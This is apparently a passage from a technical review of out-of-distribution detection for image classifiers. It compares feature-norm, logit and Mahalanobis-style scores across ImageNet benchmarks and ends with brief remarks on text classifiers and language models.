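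Training gives some reason to expect small features from foreign inputs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that the features of foreign inputs tend to gather around a single point, F*. They explain this by following the features through training. With random initial weights, a network typically maps all inputs close to the same point. Gradient descent then moves the features F(x) of an input at the rate

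dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

The sum runs over the training inputs xₘ, and gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, computed here for the features instead of the output. If Θ is small between x and every training input, the features of x hardly move and stay near F*.

Huang and colleagues estimate F* by averaging the features of random noise images, and score an input by ‖F(x) − F*‖. Unlike in the other distance-based scores, a large distance means that the input is familiar. In a network trained to recognize faces, the images closest to F* showed no faces, those farther away showed blurred faces, and the farthest showed clear ones. For their benchmark results, Huang and colleagues combined several layers, using weights tuned on a sample that included images from the foreign dataset, which a real detector would not have.

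The observation covers only inputs of bounded size. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger α, its features can move arbitrarily far from F*, and it would then count as very familiar under this score. F* also does not have to lie at the origin, so features that gather around it are small only if F* is small.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that images unlike the training data often have smaller norms, because cross-entropy loss pushes up the norms of training images. It adds that unrecognizable or deliberately altered images can still activate a network strongly. Its method measures the norm in an earlier part of the network. To choose that part, it creates artificial out-of-distribution images from the training data and picks the part where their norms fall furthest below those of the originals.

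According to Müller and Hein, Park and colleagues argued in 2023 that the norm of the final features is equivalent to a confidence score and is typically smaller for foreign inputs. Müller and Hein reply that the evidence for this comes mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. In the standard ImageNet networks they tested, NINCO photographs often had larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs, while noise and simple synthetic images tended to have smaller ones.

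These results are compatible if the norm depends on the kind of foreign input. A black image contains few of the patterns a network responds to, but a photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain many of them. This also fits the results of Kang and colleagues, who found weaker activations mainly for images altered by noise, blur or rotation. A detector that treats every input with a small norm as foreign might therefore catch the black image and miss the animal.

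Müller and Hein attribute the poor result of SwinV2-B partly to the many NINCO photographs with comparatively small features, but the larger norms of NINCO photographs also complicate this explanation. If the norms vary widely, many NINCO photographs can have small features even though others have large ones. But if NINCO photographs often have larger norms than ImageNet photographs, small norms cannot account for all of the 58.2% that the detector accepted. The badly fitting shared covariance probably explains much of the rest.

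Training can make the norm more informative. Müller and Hein describe two methods from 2024 that train a classifier on features scaled to unit length, then use the norm from before the scaling as the score. They suggest that norm-based scores may need this kind of training, which would rule them out for most existing networks.

### What scaling gives up

Softmax confidence can be misleading when feature vectors are long, and the Mahalanobis distance can make inputs look familiar just because their vectors are short. Scaling the vectors fixes the problem with short ones, but the distance then no longer grows with vector length, which is how it detects very distant inputs. In the example, (2000, 0) looks exactly as familiar after scaling as the mean of S.

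Scaling can also worsen detection on ordinary photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, it improved detection on NINCO, lowering FPR95 from 69.9% to 61.0%. But it raised average FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0% on a group of far-OOD datasets that includes textures and photographs of species. The same network passed all 17 unit tests without scaling and failed one with it.

A large norm does not always indicate a foreign input, though. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a perfect image of a cat could look foreign only because its feature norm is unusually high, like the member of L at (0, 16). Its method trains a separate network to estimate how common a feature vector is, and scaling the features to unit length substantially improved its detection of far-OOD images.

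The more recent *MahaVar* keeps the scaling used in Mahalanobis++ and adds the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. Suppose two inputs both have a squared distance of 5 from the nearest of four class means. If the other three squared distances are all 20, the variance is 42, but if they are all 8, it is only 1.7. The input with the larger variance gets the more familiar score. On ImageNet, *MahaVar* did better than Mahalanobis++ on average across a ResNet-50 and two transformers. Because it also uses unit-length features, it still cannot distinguish (2, 0) from (2000, 0).

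A detector could compute the distance both with and without scaling and flag an input if either is too large. In the example, the distance without scaling would catch (2000, 0), and the distance with scaling would catch (0.2, 0.2). The detector would still miss (0.2, 0), which is short but points in the same direction as class S. Catching that input requires a separate check for norms that are too small for the predicted class. This check would work well for S, whose norms are nearly all between 1 and 3. In a network like SwinV2-B, where norms vary widely even within a class, it would have to accept a much wider range of norms or reject a larger share of ordinary photographs.

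## Which kind of score works better on current models?

Distance-based scores do better on average, but the margin depends on the network, the foreign images and whether the detector first scales the features to unit length. The broadest comparison is by Müller and Hein, who ran 16 scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, from ResNets to large vision transformers, with ImageNet accuracies between 75.5% and 90.1%. They proposed one of the scores, Mahalanobis++ (the Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features), so its lead calls for some caution, but they have less of a stake in how the older scores rank.

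### Averages over 44 networks

The table gives FPR95 in percent, with AUROC in the last column. NINCO and SSB-hard, two collections of photographs from new classes, count as near-OOD. Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O count as far-OOD.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five | AUROC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65.6 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 64.0 | 45.7 | 53.0 | 0.815 |
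| Maximum logit | 62.0 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 0.844 |
| GEN | 60.5 | 32.3 | 43.6 | 0.884 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.5 | 35.1 | 48.9 | 0.866 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 | 42.5 | 0.891 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 | 41.8 | 0.898 |
| NNGuide | 63.9 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 0.885 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 28.1 | 41.9 | 0.891 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9 | 23.0 | 34.9 | 0.912 |

GEN is a kind of entropy computed from the largest class probabilities, so it is a logit-based score. NNGuide and ViM are hybrids. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a nearest-neighbour score, and ViM weighs the energy score against the part of the features outside their main directions.

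The plain Mahalanobis distance accepts about ten percentage points fewer foreign images than confidence does. But GEN comes within about one percentage point of the Mahalanobis distance without using the features. Part of confidence's disadvantage must therefore come from using only the largest probability.

Mahalanobis++ performs much better than both. It had the lowest average FPR95 of all 16 scores on 30 of the 44 networks. On every network, it accepted fewer foreign images on average than confidence, maximum logit or energy. GEN did better than Mahalanobis++ on one network, by 0.7 points.

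Mahalanobis++ still accepts more than half of the near-OOD images. Its average FPR95 over all five datasets is lowest on EVA02-L, a large transformer, where it is 17.7%, compared with 27.0% for confidence.

### The same architecture with a different winner

Without scaling, the order of the scores can reverse from one network to the next. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five datasets:

| Network | Confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
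|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 54.0 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 44.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 62.4 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 49.9 | 40.1 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 43.4 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B augreg, pretrained | 46.5 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 28.3 |

The first two networks have the same architecture but different training losses. A score that ranks images at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so energy is useless on the ordinary ResNet-50 and the Mahalanobis distance is useless on the contrastive one. Which score looks better therefore depends on which of these two networks is tested.

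Pretraining has a similar effect on SwinV2-B. The Mahalanobis distance beats energy on the version trained only on ImageNet-1K, and energy beats the Mahalanobis distance on the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k. (The pretrained version also takes larger images, so pretraining may not be the only cause.)

Energy had a lower average FPR95 than the plain Mahalanobis distance on 11 of the 26 networks pretrained on data beyond ImageNet-1K, but on only 1 of the other 18, the contrastive ResNet-50. Confidence beat the plain distance on 3 of the 44. Pretraining tends to help every score, and it can help energy a great deal. For ConvNeXt-B, it lowered energy's FPR95 from 90.9% to 40.1% and that of Mahalanobis++ from 44.6% to 24.3%.

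### New classes, scenes and textures

The two kinds of score are good at different kinds of foreign images. For the pretrained SwinV2-B, the average hides a clear split:

| Foreign images | Confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 63.8 | 47.8 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 62.0 |
| NINCO | 48.2 | 38.3 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| Textures | 51.7 | 50.9 | 35.4 | 41.5 | 28.7 |
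| OpenImage-O | 32.5 | 26.3 | 18.5 | 23.2 | 9.7 |
| iNaturalist | 21.1 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Energy does better than both unscaled Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours on the two near-OOD sets, but worse than both on the three far-OOD sets. On SSB-hard it even beats Mahalanobis++, by 14 points.

Liu and colleagues, who limit extreme values in the stored training features, found a similar split for a ResNet-50 in 2025. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes, and SSD is a detector built on the Mahalanobis distance:

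| Foreign images | Confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours | SSD | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 29.7 | 20.9 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 19.0 |
| SUN | 59.7 | 46.9 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 40.5 |
| Places | 61.0 | 51.2 | 60.7 | 65.5 | 50.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 48.3 | 42.2 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 31.1 |
| Textures | 49.9 | 39.4 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 15.7 |

SSD is the best of the five on textures and the worst on species and on one of the two scene collections. Distances work poorly on the iNaturalist species with this ResNet-50 but very well with the pretrained SwinV2-B. One plausible reason is that ImageNet-21k contains many more kinds of animals and plants than ImageNet-1K, so pretraining on it gives a network features that tell species apart.

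The labels "near" and "far" are no help here. Liu and colleagues treat iNaturalist as near-OOD, while Müller and Hein treat it as far-OOD.

The plain Mahalanobis distance often accepts synthetic black or single-colour images that confidence rejects. None of the five datasets contains such images, so the averages don't reflect this failure.

### How the choice of test sets affects the ranking

Averages over several datasets depend on which datasets a researcher includes. In Liu and colleagues' results, nearest neighbours average 38.9% over all five datasets and energy averages 40.1%, where lower is better. Without Textures, nearest neighbours average 44.7% and energy does better, at 40.3%. In the 44-network comparison, nearest neighbours and maximum logit are almost tied, at 48.9% and 49.0%, averaged over three far-OOD sets and two near-OOD sets. If near and far counted equally, nearest neighbours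 would average 52.3% and maximum logit would be ahead, at 51.2%.

Two networks called ResNet-50 can also give very different results. With the energy score, Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50 has an average FPR95 of 96.5% on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures. The ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues has 34.2% on the same datasets, close to the 33.9% of Müller and Hein's contrastive ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues' results for confidence, maximum logit, nearest neighbours and NNGuide are also within one point of the contrastive network's, so they probably used that network or one much like it. If so, it is puzzling that ViM averages 21.9% on these datasets in one paper and 61.7% in the other. The gap suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the choice of score.

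Test sets can also contain images that are not foreign at all. According to Müller and Hein, *In or Out?* found that most of the foreign datasets in the OpenOOD benchmark include some images of ImageNet classes. Let c be the share of such images in a test set. If a detector accepts a share F of the truly foreign images and a share A of the mislabelled ones, its measured FPR95 is

(1 − c)F + cA

Suppose 20% of the test images labelled foreign are actually ordinary (c). A detector that accepts 30% of the truly foreign images (F) and 95% of the mislabelled ones (A) gets a measured FPR95 of 43%. A second detector, with F = 35% and A = 50%, gets 38%, which looks better even though it accepts more foreign images and wrongly rejects half of the mislabelled ordinary ones. A confidence-based detector could get a better score this way if many of the mislabelled images show several objects, since such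 images tend to get low confidence.

NINCO avoids this contamination because its creators checked every image. Averaged over the 44 networks, FPR95 on NINCO is 42.9% for Mahalanobis++, 52.0% for GEN, 53.8% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, 58.9% for confidence and 61.5% for nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis++ still leads, so contamination does not explain its advantage. The plain distance, which has a small lead over GEN overall, falls slightly behind it on NINCO.

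Pretraining also makes it less clear which images count as foreign. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on that collection may have already learned them, even though they are not among the ImageNet-1K classes used in its final training.

### Does combining the two kinds of score help?

A simple model shows when adding two scores should help. Suppose each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both familiar and foreign inputs, and its mean differs by 1 between the two groups. Each score then has an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores are independent, the means of their sum differ by 2 while its standard deviation rises only to √2, so the sum has an AUROC of 0.84. If the two scores are always equal, their sum is no better than either one. If one score has an AUROC of 0.92 and the other is noise, adding them lowers the AUROC to 0.84.

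Li and colleagues normalized the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence of real networks and added them. On textures, the sum did better than either score alone for some networks. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD it had no clear advantage, and ViM did not consistently beat the separate scores either. Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of score sometimes fail on the same images. For example, if a foreign image has the same features as a training image, its logits are also the same, so every combination of the two scores fails.

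The results on the 44 networks are somewhat more favourable. NNGuide had a lower average FPR95 than both energy and nearest neighbours on 31 of them. The exceptions include all six ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, not counting its augreg2 variant. Nearest neighbours do badly on those six, so multiplying the energy score by the nearest-neighbour score makes it worse, much as the noise does in the simple model. ViM beat both energy and the plain Mahalanobis distance on 19 of the 44 networks.

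Combining feature distances with logits often helps, but repairing the distance helped more. Mahalanobis++, which uses no logits, beat ViM on 37 of the 44 networks and NNGuide on 42.

### MahaVar and the evidence from 2026

*MahaVar*, from May 2026, adds to Mahalanobis++ the variance of an input's distances to all the class means, multiplied by a weight α.

The motivation is neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out evenly. In the ideal case, an ordinary image lies exactly on its own class mean and at the same distance K from the other C − 1 means. Its squared distances are then one 0 and C − 1 copies of K², and their variance is

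(C − 1)K⁴ / C²

An input equally far from every mean has a variance of 0, so a low variance suggests that no class fits particularly well.

The paper compares 17 scores on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, with the same five foreign datasets that Müller and Hein used. These are some of the averages:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.808 | 66.4% |
| Energy | 0.736 | 70.2% |
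| Nearest neighbours | 0.834 | 63.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 62.9% |
| ViM | 0.859 | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.878 | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 0.886 | 44.7% |

Confidence is slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance by AUROC and slightly worse by FPR95. Mahalanobis++ again leads all the older scores, this time in a comparison by researchers who did not invent it, although their own method builds on it and ranks first.

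MahaVar improves most over Mahalanobis++ on species photographs, where FPR95 fell from 22.2% to 16.1%. On textures, FPR95 rose slightly, from 35.3% to 35.8%. The variance alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.599.

The gain also depends on the network. C class means can spread out evenly only if the network has at least C − 1 features. ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes, which is too few, and its AUROC rose by only 0.003, compared with 0.012 for each of the other two networks.

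The weight α needs tuning, and the paper's values were tuned on validation images from OpenImage-O, one of the five foreign datasets. Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune, so the comparison is slightly unequal. But a version of MahaVar without α did as well on ResNet-50 (AUROC 0.884, against 0.882 for the tuned version), so tuning does not explain the gain on that network.

The performance of some logit-based scores varies between networks far more than MahaVar's does. ASH-S removes small activations, enlarges the rest and then computes the energy score. On ResNet-50, ASH-S and a related score called SCALE performed best. On Swin-B, ASH-S had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually ranked foreign images as more familiar than ImageNet images.

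Distances have less of an advantage on smaller networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, energy had the lowest FPR95 of all 17 scores, at 39.8%, against 45.6% for MahaVar and 66.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, MahaVar had the lowest FPR95, at 68.0%, against 79.9% for confidence and 90.7% for the plain distance.

### What the averages say about the mechanisms

The plain Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 14.9 points lower than confidence on far-OOD images, but only 3.1 points lower on near-OOD images. This fits the explanation that distances detect unusual values in features that hardly affect the choice of class. A close-up of woven fabric produces many such values, while a photograph of an unfamiliar bird produces fewer because it shares most of its features with the birds in the training data.

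Feature distances seem to work better when the features are richer. In Müller and Hein's tests on CIFAR-100, switching from confidence to the Mahalanobis distance reduced the FPR95 of a ResNet-18 from 80.6% to 79.5%, and that of a small pretrained vision transformer from 52.2% to 25.5%. The two networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so either could explain the larger drop.

Scaling features to unit length can't fully explain why Mahalanobis++ works well, because the nearest-neighbour score also uses unit-length features and does worse than confidence on near-OOD images. The results in *MahaVar* suggest that measuring from class means helps. Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean had an average AUROC of 0.874, close to the 0.878 of Mahalanobis distance and well above the 0.834 of nearest neighbours. On those three networks, at least, using class means mattered more than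 adjusting for the spread of the features in each direction.

These averages don't test the theorem about ReLU networks, because every image in the benchmarks has ordinary pixel values. Mahalanobis++ does well on these benchmarks even though it ignores the length of the features, so its success on photographs comes from the features' direction.

### Text classifiers and language models

There is much less evidence on text. Li and colleagues tested BART with only logit-based scores, so their results show that those scores can fail on text but not whether distances would do better. Ren and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT models, and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than confidence on chatbot requests and much worse on bacterial DNA. As with images, either kind of score can work better on the same architecture.

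Distance-based detectors can work well on transformer features, as the vision transformers among the 44 networks show. That result does not carry over directly to a language model that generates text, because such a model chooses each next token (a word or part of a word) from a large vocabulary rather than choosing from a fixed list of topics or tasks. Many tokens can reasonably follow "My favourite colour is", so low confidence is correct there even though the sentence is ordinary.

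Feature distances raise a different problem in language models. If each token counts as a class, its class mean averages the features of every context in which that token came next, and the contexts before a common word such as "the" have little in common. A detector could compare whole passages instead, but its designer must then choose a layer and a way to combine the features of hundreds of tokens. An image classifier with one feature vector per photograph doesn't require these choices, so ImageNet rankings are weak evidence about which score would work best for a language model.
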